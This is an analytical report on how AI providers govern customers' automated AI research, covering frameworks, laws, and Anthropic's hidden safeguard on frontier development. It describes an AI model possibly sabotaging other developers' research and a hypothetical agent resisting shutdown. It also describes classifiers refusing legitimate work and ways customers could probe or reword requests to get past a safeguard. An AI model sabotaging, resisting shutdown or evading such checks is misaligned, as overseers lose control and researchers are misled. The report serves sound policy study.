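- The improved system does at least part of the next round (grade 2 or 3).
- The customer is working on a model near the frontier (grade 3) or has a large amount of computing (grade 2 or 3).
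- Either human review or safeguards are poor (grade 2 or 3).

The other harms depend on different combinations of factors. A customer is a careless rival if it has a near-frontier model, grade 3 for computing and poor safeguards, no matter who runs the next round. Sabotage is a concern wherever the hosted model does important work on a near-frontier model, especially if people review little of that work.

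### Six invented customers

The customers below are invented, but their projects are realistic.

- A retailer runs AutoML software every night to predict sales. The software puts the best program into use without anyone looking at it.
- A firm fine-tunes the model that orders results on its search page, partly on records of what people clicked after the last update. An engineer examines each new version.
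- A student leaves an agent running overnight to speed up the training of a small language model, and reads the scores in the morning.
- A safety team wants a pretraining pipeline so that it can train mid-sized models on text without dangerous material and test whether they are harder to misuse. Researchers write up and check every change.
- A startup's coding agent rewrites its own scaffold and replaces itself whenever a new version scores higher. Nobody reads the changes, and the company has tested the agent for only a few kinds of misuse.
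- A well-funded laboratory is training a successor to its own leading model. The current model writes training data and grades answers for the next one, while the provider's model helps with the code. Experts examine each round, but the laboratory has told the provider nothing about its safeguards.

| Customer | What it is improving | Next round | Computing | Human review | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
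| Retailer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Search firm | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Student | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Safety team | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Startup | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Laboratory | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Unknown |

The retailer gets the worst possible grade for human review, but a mistake would probably leave it overstocked with umbrellas. Lack of review matters only when the system could cause more harm than that.

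The search firm gets a higher grade than the startup for what it is improving, although its model can only rank search results. The scale is flawed because it gives small models of every kind the same grade. The other criteria compensate in this case, because the search model does not run the next round and the firm uses only modest computing power.

The student's agent has nearly the same task that Anthropic uses to test its models' research ability, so a spectacular result would be weak evidence about the student. When Anthropic reran its test on a fixed type of processor in June, Mythos 5 sped up the training code about 70-fold on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59% higher than in the original test, because the earlier measurements had depended on which processor each run got. The student's project would become more worrying if the small model started to propose experiments itself, but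 a model of that size probably could not propose useful ones.

The safety team is the customer most likely to suffer from a rule based on the type of code. Its request for a pretraining pipeline could look the same as the laboratory's. The team's models stay well below the frontier, people run every round, and experts read every change, but the request might not include any of this. The team also has reason to worry about sabotage, even though it lacks the resources that pathway 7 assumes. If a model quietly spoiled the team's experiments, other researchers could conclude that a useful safety method did not work.

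The startup is harder to judge. It runs a complete self-improvement loop that nobody supervises, so it gets the worst grades on two criteria. Under the rule it is not yet hazardous, because it uses little computing power and its agent cannot go far beyond what the hosted model allows. It would become hazardous if the startup rented several hundred processors and let the agent train an open model to replace the hosted one in running the loop. The startup could do this within a week, so a provider that graded it only once would miss the change.

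The startup could also become more dangerous without doing anything new if the provider released a much stronger model. The startup's grades would stay the same, because they leave out the hosted model's ability, which is the same for every customer who uses that model. The provider therefore has to reconsider the rule with each major release. Anthropic's February report similarly lists events that would put its own conclusions in doubt. One is a new model whose reasoning has improved by at least as much as frontier models' reasoning did in three months of early 2025.

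The laboratory meets the first two conditions of the rule, and its experts examine each round, so the decision depends on its safeguards. If they are poor, it is running a hazardous loop and is also a careless rival. If they are good, it is neither, but it could still be a victim of sabotage. The provider knows less about these safeguards than about the other facts, so two reviewers who agree on every other grade could still reach opposite decisions if only one gives the laboratory the benefit of the doubt. The rule should therefore have reviewers record a missing fact as unknown and ask the customer.

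A provider can test whether the grades are clear by having two reviewers assess the same customers separately. If the reviewers often disagree about a grade despite having the same facts, its wording needs revising. They would probably disagree about the boundary between "examines each round" and "sees only scores", because many engineers look closely at some rounds and skim others.

### Whether a border exists

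All this assumes that a rule can separate frontier development from other AI research. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov doubts that a classifier can do it. Developers use the same methods to pretrain a frontier system as they do to pretrain a small model for their own product, including the methods for loading data and for dividing and coordinating work across processors. None of the code "carries a scale tag a classifier can read".

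This is a good objection to judging customers by their code, but a weaker one to drawing a line at all. Some code reveals its scale, for example through settings for ten thousand processors, but a customer can easily leave those settings out of a request. The customer still knows the number of processors, even when the provider does not. The criteria rely on facts of this kind, so they can separate the safety team from the laboratory when the two cannot be told apart by their code.

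Scale is also a matter of degree, and no single extra processor turns a small project into a frontier one, so the exact position of any computing threshold would be arbitrary. Many workable rules are arbitrary in the same way. Some traffic laws, for example, require headlights from a fixed time after sunset, and drivers can follow them even though no exact minute separates dusk from night. Any reasonable computing threshold would put the retailer and the laboratory on opposite sides.

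The border in AI also moves as the frontier advances. Anthropic has already changed its published examples. The June list included pretraining pipelines, but *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* now lists distributed training infrastructure, chip design and the development of kernels for certain non-standard chips instead. Kernels are low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a processor. The safety team cannot conclude that pretraining pipelines are now allowed, because the list gives only examples. It would have to submit the request to find out.

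A rule with a wide grey zone can still work if the provider treats doubtful cases more gently than clear ones. Anthropic describes the restricted frontier tasks as narrow but its blocking safeguards as "intentionally broad", so it expects them to catch some legitimate work. In its apps, a flagged request about frontier development normally falls back to Claude Opus 5, and the customer sees a notice of the switch. This might slow the safety team's progress on one part of its project. Banning the team's account on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

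Anthropic's safeguards are even broader in biology, where they cover a large fraction of the requests it considers dual-use (useful for both good and harmful purposes), in fields such as virology and drug design. The company does not currently recommend Fable for professional biology research. It accepted this limitation because misuse of Fable in biology could be catastrophic.

The same reasoning gives less support to a wide zone around AI research, because everyone agrees that a new biological weapon would be harmful, whereas Anthropic is unsure how harmful it is to accelerate other developers. The case is stronger if the aim is to prevent uncontrolled loops, but then the zone should cover unsupervised agents like the startup's, which a list of frontier training tools leaves out.

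mkotlikov also objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as frontier development. This matters most in the grey zone, where the company has the most room for judgment and may be judging its own competitors. Published criteria would limit that room, because a customer could dispute a particular grade and a second reviewer could check it. The provider would still need to learn who reviews the customer's work, how much computing it uses and what it plans to build, and it could rarely find this out without asking.

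## What terms of service, safety frameworks and laws say

A provider that wants to question a customer about its research needs some basis for doing so, such as a rule the customer has accepted in a contract or usage policy. Safety frameworks describe how AI companies will handle dangerous abilities in their own models, and recent laws on advanced AI place duties mainly on the companies that develop it. Anthropic and OpenAI define automated AI research most carefully in their safety frameworks, where the definitions apply to their own laboratories.

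### Rules for customers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people using the Claude app, businesses using the API, customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, and end users of other firms' products that contain Claude. It prohibits some things in every use and adds conditions for particular uses, including agents.

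Anthropic says its policy on how people use Claude does not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". A company doing AI research therefore breaks the policy only if it does the research in a way that a specific rule forbids.

Anthropic revises its usage policy every year. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that most of the latest changes clarify existing rules, with new examples for the longer and more independent work that Claude now does. The company drew on a year of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. It also added rules against abusing its models and controls for cases where Claude takes physical actions autonomously, such as moving a robot arm. The overview of the changes does not mention AI research, and it lists no new controls for customers who use Claude to train its replacement.

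A yearly revision is slow for this subject. If models' efficiency at choosing experiments, which TasteVal measured, keeps doubling every three months, it will grow about 16-fold between revisions. Anthropic can change the policy sooner, and promises to update it as risks evolve.

Anthropic's contracts separately ban customers from building competing models, and its safeguard on frontier LLM development helps to enforce that ban. A related concern is distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Distillation lets a rival copy expensive work cheaply, but a self-improvement loop does not require it. The hosted model might write the training code and choose the experiments while all the training data come from somewhere else.

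A hypothetical small company is training a general chat model for Icelandic speakers. Claude writes much of the code, but engineers read every change, and the finished model will be weaker than several that anyone can download for free. The company adds almost nothing to the danger from AI, but it plans to sell a chat model in competition with Anthropic, so a ban on competing models would probably apply to it.

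The other customer is a trading firm whose agent runs on 300 processors and trains its own successor every week. Nobody at the firm reads the changes or has tested what the agent can do outside trading. This is a hazardous loop under the rule proposed earlier, because the system runs its own next round with a lot of computing power and poor review. But a ban on competing models would probably not cover it, because the firm sells no AI and uses the agent only for its own trades.

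Anthropic could still try to act against the trading firm under its usage policy, whose stated purpose is to keep Anthropic's products from contributing to real-world harm. But the firm has harmed nobody until something goes wrong, and it can learn little from a statement of purpose about what it should do differently.

Other providers' contracts may differ from Anthropic's, but any ban on competition would have the same mismatch. It would apply to customers because of what they sell, even though the hazard depends on how they run their research.

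A clause about hazardous loops would have to rely on other facts. It could require customers to notify the provider before letting a system carry out part of its own further development on more than 100 processors, and to have an expert examine each round. The Icelandic company would have nothing to report, since its engineers run every round. The trading firm would have to hire a reviewer or stop. A dishonest firm could ignore the clause, because the provider cannot see its processors, but the provider would have grounds to ask questions and to close the account if the answers were false.

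### How OpenAI and Anthropic define the danger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Version 2, from April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for what it calls automated R&D (research and development). Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

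| Threshold | What has to happen | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | A model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Applies its High standard of security |
| OpenAI: Critical | A model becomes a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halts further development until it has specified good enough safeguards and security |
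| Anthropic: Automated R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that probably relate to automation | Carries out plans for security, internal monitoring, tests of its models and public reporting |

OpenAI's self-improvement category covers the ability "to accelerate AI research, including to increase the system's own capability". This definition is broader than a self-improvement loop, because a model that only helps human researchers also counts. An earlier version of the framework grouped self-improvement with other forms of autonomy. OpenAI separated them because AI capabilities might accelerate in a way that is hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse.

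The High threshold depends on how much a model helps OpenAI's own researchers, compared with their situation in 2024. A model that passed it would presumably help customers' researchers too, but OpenAI does not have to measure that.

For the Critical threshold, OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3. The same amount of progress would have to take about four weeks, which implies that it originally took about 20 weeks. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, since the company could confirm it only after several months of such fast progress. The leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, could meet the threshold before any acceleration is visible.

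Anthropic repeatedly rewrote its policy's condition about the pace of AI progress in 2026. In version 3.0, from February, the condition was whether a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. Readers noticed that "progress" could mean either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, it clarified in version 3.1, in April, that it meant capabilities.

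Under the July version, AI does not cross the threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress, such as new processors arriving more slowly. Research would be going much faster than it could without AI, but overall progress would be no faster than before, and the two trends might go on cancelling out. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

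Under the current wording, progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, their combined effect grows by

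3 × 3 = 9 times.

A ninefold annual gain compounds to 9² = 81-fold over two years, so doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than an 18-fold one. On the same figures, OpenAI's fivefold pace would bring a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, in one year. OpenAI's test of pace is much more demanding than Anthropic's, although their different baselines rule out an exact comparison.

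A provider could not easily apply either test to a customer. The trading firm has no record of three earlier generations built without AI, so there is no normal pace against which to measure a doubling. The tests suit a large laboratory with a long history, though even there the results can be hard to interpret.

Anthropic faced this difficulty in November. It had told potential investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for a doubled pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced in a second amendment on November 10 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not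 meet the threshold.

Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. METR had already thought it plausible that the mid-July models were past the threshold. The news also makes Anthropic's earlier findings less reassuring to a provider. If the company now expects its future models to double the pace, it should also consider what customers could do with those models once it sells them.

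### Whether the duties reach customers

OpenAI's High threshold leads to different duties in the three areas. For biology and chemistry, the framework requires security controls and safeguards against misuse before OpenAI offers the model to outsiders. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against a misaligned model when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. For self-improvement, it lists only security controls, which are meant to prevent theft of the model and don't restrict what paying customers do with it.

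OpenAI's general rule for High capabilities gives it little reason to restrict customers' self-improvement loops. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises that any system with a High capability will have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk before release. The risk it associates with High self-improvement is that OpenAI itself could later reach the Critical threshold without having invested enough in safety research, operations and security.

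The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical threshold, but OpenAI has not yet specified the safeguards that would let it resume. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same criticism of the Critical thresholds generally. A halt could keep a stronger model from customers, but it would not by itself affect what they do with the models they already have.

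OpenAI has safeguards on its public products. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists blocking and monitoring among its methods. The framework specifically requires such measures for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but not for self-improvement.

OpenAI's more recent plans also focus on its own research. In August, after a security incident involving Hugging Face and signs that a coming model might have Critical hacking ability, it paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. It promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together. OpenAI's *Towards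 safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, adds that any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, should continue only if it has structured safety documentation.

OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher, so it would have trouble treating automated AI research as harmful in itself. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also sets a goal of finding ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". A customer rule based on the same thinking would permit automated research and require people to supervise it.

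Anthropic's duties are mostly internal too. At its threshold, the company plans ambitious security projects, complete logs of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of how its models behave. It also plans to publish risk reports and have at least one outside expert review them. For the safeguards that customers meet, Anthropic wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's restrictions) than all participants in its public reward program combined.

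A note on the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy helps explain this inward focus. The company had an earlier threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the main danger it associated with that threshold was AI systems sabotaging work inside the laboratory. That could happen even if no customer used the systems and no one stole them.

The current policy does include a standard for customers, but only among its recommendations for the whole industry. A developer whose models reach the threshold should make a strong argument that "no user or team of users" will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using the developer's products or by stealing a model. This includes teams backed by powerful states. The developer would probably have to restrict its models' behavior or quickly detect violations of its usage policy, using measures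 that even well-funded teams could not reliably get around. The standard would cover the trading firm if the firm's loop could lead to a catastrophe.

Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard if other developers do not. It reasons that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI likewise says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

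This argument is reasonable about pausing a laboratory's research, but weaker about restricting a few customers. A provider can refuse to serve an unsupervised loop without delaying its own next model. It would lose some revenue, and the customer might move to a less careful provider, so the restriction would achieve less than if every provider adopted it. Even so, the customer might have to settle for a weaker model.

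Anthropic recommends tighter control over insiders than its own usage policy imposes on customers. Developers at this threshold would probably need an internal usage policy, with controls that keep all employees, including the chief executive, from getting around it. Employees may have tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, which is a good reason to watch them closely. But they work among colleagues who can notice a badly supervised experiment, while a customer may be working alone.

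### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both call for developers to describe how they manage the most serious risks from their models. OpenAI does so for both in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework covers risks from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the company's most advanced models, which can include harm that begins with a customer's use.

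This framework sets a much lower bar for harm than OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, whose threshold is thousands of deaths. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in one incident.

OpenAI's framework places self-improvement under loss of control, which it defines as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The model might evade its developer's controls or a user's. The framework sorts models into three tiers. A Tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, can work alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

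These tiers rank models, so they cannot distinguish a careful customer from a reckless one who uses the same model. They also fit poorly when a customer loses control of something it built itself. If the trading firm used an OpenAI model to train its agent and the agent escaped control, OpenAI's own model might still be working as intended. The framework would cover the case more clearly if that model had materially contributed to a large disaster, but by then it would be too late to supervise the loop.

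New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California already requires published frameworks and allows 15 days for incident reports. These duties apply to developers, not to customers who only rent a model. A provider could still restrict customers as one of the safeguards in its framework.

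Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), a proposal mainly for the US federal government, would have the law name four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. The last is on the list because it could accelerate or amplify the other three. Large developers would have to test their models for each risk, publish an assessment at least every six months, and have an independent evaluator examine it. A government agency could seek penalties against developers that failed to run the required tests.

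The proposal would apply only to companies that develop models needing more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. A company would also need more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI, or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development.

The trading firm would almost certainly be exempt. If each of its 300 processors carried out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100, reaching the limit would take

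10²⁵ ÷ (300 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 83 million seconds,

or more than two and a half years of continuous training. The firm could start from an open model that had already used more computing than that, and the proposal leaves unclear whether this would count. But the firm would still be exempt unless it also met one of the financial limits.

There is a good case for putting the duties on large developers, because a regulator can supervise a handful of them far more easily than thousands of customers, and their safeguards affect everyone who uses their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes a related argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on choices by the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. High limits also spare small companies a great deal of paperwork, but a small company can supervise its research as badly as a large one.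 Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need less computing power over time, and suggests that a limit based on capabilities might eventually make sense.

The rules on incidents would miss some early warnings as well. A developer would have to report a loss of control that caused death or injury, or a model that deceived the developer to escape its monitoring. If the trading firm's agent resisted a shutdown for an afternoon and then lost some money, neither description would fit. The firm would have no duty to report the incident, and its provider might never hear of it.

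The proposal could affect customers more directly through its penalties. In extreme cases, an agency could make a developer restrict the use of already released models if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. More often, customers would notice the law only through their provider, which would have to assess how much risk from automated research remained after its safeguards. To do that, the provider would need some idea of how many of its customers run hazardous loops.

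## Anthropic's safeguard on frontier LLM development

Anthropic began restricting its customers' AI research on June 9, 2026, the day it released Claude Fable 5, although no law or published policy clearly required it to. It disclosed the restriction on page 13 of a 319-page system card. By the end of the next day, it had apologized for hiding the restriction from affected customers and promised a visible one.

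### The hidden version

Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted it at length. Fable 5 would be less effective on requests aimed at frontier LLM development, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic gave three examples of how it might do this:

- Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model reads it, for instance by adding an instruction to give only general advice.
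- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal calculations while it runs, to push the output toward or away from some kind of behavior.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often as an add-on that the provider can attach for flagged requests and leave off for the rest.

If an engineer had asked why a training run on 500 processors kept stalling, Fable 5 would still have answered under its own name, but it might have listed the usual causes and missed the actual one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* preserves another line of the original, in which Anthropic expected Claude to keep responding helpfully and to change little, except that it would be less effective at developing frontier models. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

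Anthropic's safeguard made the new model itself worse at certain tasks, by an amount that only Anthropic could know. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* both wrongly describe it as a secret switch to a weaker model, an option Anthropic had specifically ruled out. Such a switch would have given customers the normal answers of an older model, whose strengths and faults they could already know.

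Developers who read only the technical documentation would not have learned about the safeguard. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide Anthropic published on launch day, lists three categories of blocked requests: offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It omits frontier development, presumably because the hidden safeguard returned no refusal for a customer's software to detect.

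Changing a model while it runs can also have side effects. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard made Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, fail repeatedly at reasoning and show what the company calls apparent distress. The launched version did not increase those signs. In interviews during development, Mythos 5 raised concerns about the safeguard, and Anthropic says the central ones were resolved by launch. The prototypes show that weakening one skill can disturb others, so even a safeguard that flags very few requests may affect those requests more than its designers intended.

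### Anthropic's reasons

The system card's main reason for the safeguard is a worry, from section 6.1 of Anthropic's February risk report, that the company will speed up developers with weaker safeguards. That section lists ways Anthropic might unintentionally help rivals. Rivals could train their models on Claude's outputs, obtain leaked secrets, or work out Anthropic's methods by studying its models. Anthropic's commercial success could also attract investment to the whole industry and lead chipmakers to produce more.

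This list does not include customers who simply ask Claude to write training code. The safeguard therefore extends the February concern to these customers, perhaps because Fable 5 is much better at such work than the models Anthropic sold in February. Anthropic described the effects in the report as hard to quantify, and in June it was still uncertain how severe the risks were.

The original passage also cited "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Anthropic dropped this phrase when it revised the card on June 11, so its description of the safeguard no longer mentions self-improvement.

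Another reason to use a classifier is that contracts mostly restrain companies that keep their promises. Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but if a careful developer obeyed the ban and a reckless one did not, the ban would help the reckless one get ahead. A classifier applies to both, which is a good reason to enforce the rule with software, but it has no bearing on whether the software should work in secret.

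After the criticism began, a spokesperson gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a further reason, national security. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and Anthropic does not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up, for example by optimizing their own chips. This reason is much narrower than a worry about AI progress in general. It would justify blocking work on particular chips, but not blocking a pretraining pipeline that a Dutch university runs on standard American processors. Anthropic's help pages now give the example of low-level code for certain AI chips, which fits this reason better than the pretraining pipelines Anthropic named in June.

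Anthropic also has a commercial interest in not helping its rivals. All these motives would lead to much the same filter, so its design cannot show which mattered most.

### The argument over secrecy

Anthropic did not explain why it had kept the safeguard secret until it gave up the secrecy, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company argued that customers can probe a visible safeguard. A rival whose request is refused can reword it and try again, learning more from each refusal about what the classifier blocks. To prevent this, the provider has to block the rewordings too, including many that ordinary customers would use. If the safeguard is hidden, the rival cannot tell when a rewording has worked, and the provider can target the few requests that worry it most. Anthropic said this let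 it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

The argument is right about probing, but the secret would probably have lasted less time against a capable rival than it implies. The results of AI engineering are unusually easy to measure. A laboratory could give Fable 5 the same programming task in twenty different wordings, time the resulting code, and compare it with code from other models. A safeguard strong enough to slow the laboratory much would probably show up in those times. The system card had also made the safeguard's existence public. Secrecy would still have made evasion slower and more expensive, but a student who got one disappointing answer could hardly have run such a test.

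The critics cared more about trust. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the announcement "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who called it "shockingly hostile". Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is misaligned by definition. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepts that Anthropic is within its power to run visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, even if they are frustrating, but considers the hidden safeguard the damaging part. Willison went further and wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

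Once customers know that a provider secretly weakens some answers, they have to wonder whether each poor answer they get was weakened. This affects many people whose requests the classifier would never flag, including academics who test models and need to know what they are testing. A visible switch may happen more often, which is worse for the flagged customer, but the customer knows to check the answer or ask another model.

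Secrecy also hides a classifier's mistakes from the people best placed to notice them. Anthropic asks customers to report wrongly blocked requests and says the reports help it narrow its safeguards, but customers could not have reported a wrongful intervention they could not see. Anthropic would have had only its own measurements to support its claim of very few false positives and to guide any later attempt to reduce them.

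Hidden interventions could have made a misaligned model harder to catch. In its assessment of pathway 7, the risk that Claude undermines research at another AI developer, Anthropic relies partly on customers noticing "clumsy or inexplicable actions". If Anthropic were secretly making Claude worse at the same kind of research, customers would have an innocent explanation for strange results and less reason to investigate them. The assessment in the original card included a footnote about how the hidden safeguard affected the model's alignment, which Anthropic removed on June 11 as no longer relevant.

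### The reversal

Anthropic announced the change late on June 10 and apologized, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The restriction remained, but from that week a flagged request would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, as already happened with biology and cybersecurity, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal.

With a visible safeguard, AI researchers would know when it affected them, but at first it would affect more of them by mistake. Anthropic says a visible safeguard has to be broader to resist probing, and that robustness takes time to get right. In the revised card, it says it prioritized the robustness and coverage of its classifiers so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and would improve their precision later. Bricken and colleagues had described the same choice for the other categories on launch day, warning that harmless technical work would sometimes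 trigger those classifiers. Anthropic gives no new estimate in the revised section to replace the 0.03%.

A separate problem interrupted the new version soon after it started. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a documentation page that archives the system card, reports that access to both models stopped on June 12 after a US export-control directive. Fable 5 later returned, and Anthropic's API documentation listed it in November.

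### How the visible version works

Anthropic describes its detection method in most detail for cybersecurity, and the method for frontier development may be similar. One detector uses little enough compute to examine the model's internal calculations on every request. It passes suspicious requests to a separate, slower language model, which examines them more closely and can clear some that were flagged by mistake.

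According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the classifiers examine the customer's own words as well as files, search results, stored memories and anything else the model reads. An agent working on a harmless project could therefore trigger the safeguard by opening a technical article about training large models.

In the apps, a flagged request automatically switches the conversation to the weaker model, where it stays until the customer switches back. If the customer has turned automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead, and Anthropic suggests editing the message and trying again. An honest customer needs to do this after a false positive, but a rival would also do it to probe the classifier.

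The API gives customers more control but requires more work:

1. If the classifier flags a request before the model has written anything, the API returns an empty response marked as a refusal, with the category "frontier_llm".
2. If the classifier acts while the model is writing, the customer may receive part of an answer, which Anthropic advises discarding unless a fallback model continues it.
3. If the customer has set up fallback, the API sends the request to another model and names that model in its response. The customer can let Anthropic choose the model or list up to three.
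4. For about an hour, the API tries to send later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model, so that the customer does not pay for another likely refusal.

Fallback is off by default in the API. Without it, a research agent left running overnight may stop at the first refusal. Bricken and colleagues explain that when a customer runs several agents at once, only the agent that received the refusal falls back to the weaker model, while the others stay on Fable 5. A flagged research project could therefore continue mostly on the stronger model.

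The fallback model, Opus 4.8, can still be very helpful. When Anthropic reran its training-code test in June, Opus 4.8 averaged about a 33-fold speed-up, a little under half of Mythos 5's result. It did worse than the older Opus 4.7, which reached about 51-fold, because it usually stopped after one round of further improvements and accepted the result. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. A customer whose scaffold prompted the model to keep going could probably recover some of the difference, so the safeguard may hinder a persistent automated loop less than it hinders a person who asks once.

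In June, Anthropic did not charge for requests it blocked before any output. It now charges for such refusals in three categories: biology, frontier development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose categories where it measured "low volumes of false positives" as of September 2026. A customer who uses fallback pays for both the refusal and the answer.

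A low volume of false positives does not mean that most flags are correct. If the classifier flagged 100 requests a day and 60 were legitimate, the volume would be tiny beside Anthropic's total traffic, but most of the customers whose requests were refused would have done nothing wrong. On its help page for Opus, Anthropic makes the slightly different claim that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories. This is more encouraging, but the classifier can still be wrong fairly often in the categories where its rate is lowest.

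The charge may also fail to deter the rivals that worry Anthropic most. Someone probing the classifier can use short requests, which cost very little, but an honest customer whose agent triggers it late in a long session may have to pay for a request containing most of the session's history.

The system card for Fable 5 describes attempts by outside testers to break the cybersecurity safeguards, but has no comparable section on the safeguard for frontier LLM development. Outsiders therefore have little evidence about how easily a determined customer can get past this classifier by rewording requests.

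### Which models have it

In late November, Anthropic's API documentation listed six models with safety classifiers: Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Fable models and Opus 5.5 restrict frontier LLM development, but Opus 5, which is the fallback for Opus 5.5, does not. The list does not show which categories apply to Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

The newer Fable 5.2 is not on the list. It probably has the restriction too, because Anthropic's help pages describe the restriction as a feature of Fable models in general.

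The safeguard has become less prominent in Anthropic's safety documents. The system card for Fable 5.1, published in September, gives biology and cybersecurity as its examples of restricted fields in the introduction and has no section on frontier development. Someone who followed only the system cards could easily think Anthropic had dropped the restriction.

Opus 5 lacks the restriction, so a customer can ask it directly a question that Opus 5.5 would not answer. In effect, the safeguard withholds the difference between Anthropic's best models and its next best. The fallback model also improves over time. Flagged requests to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8 in June, but in the apps they now normally go to Opus 5. The safeguard therefore works more like a delay than a ban, and a customer who waits will eventually get help as good as what Anthropic withheld in June. A delay could still be useful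 if other developers improve their safeguards in the meantime.

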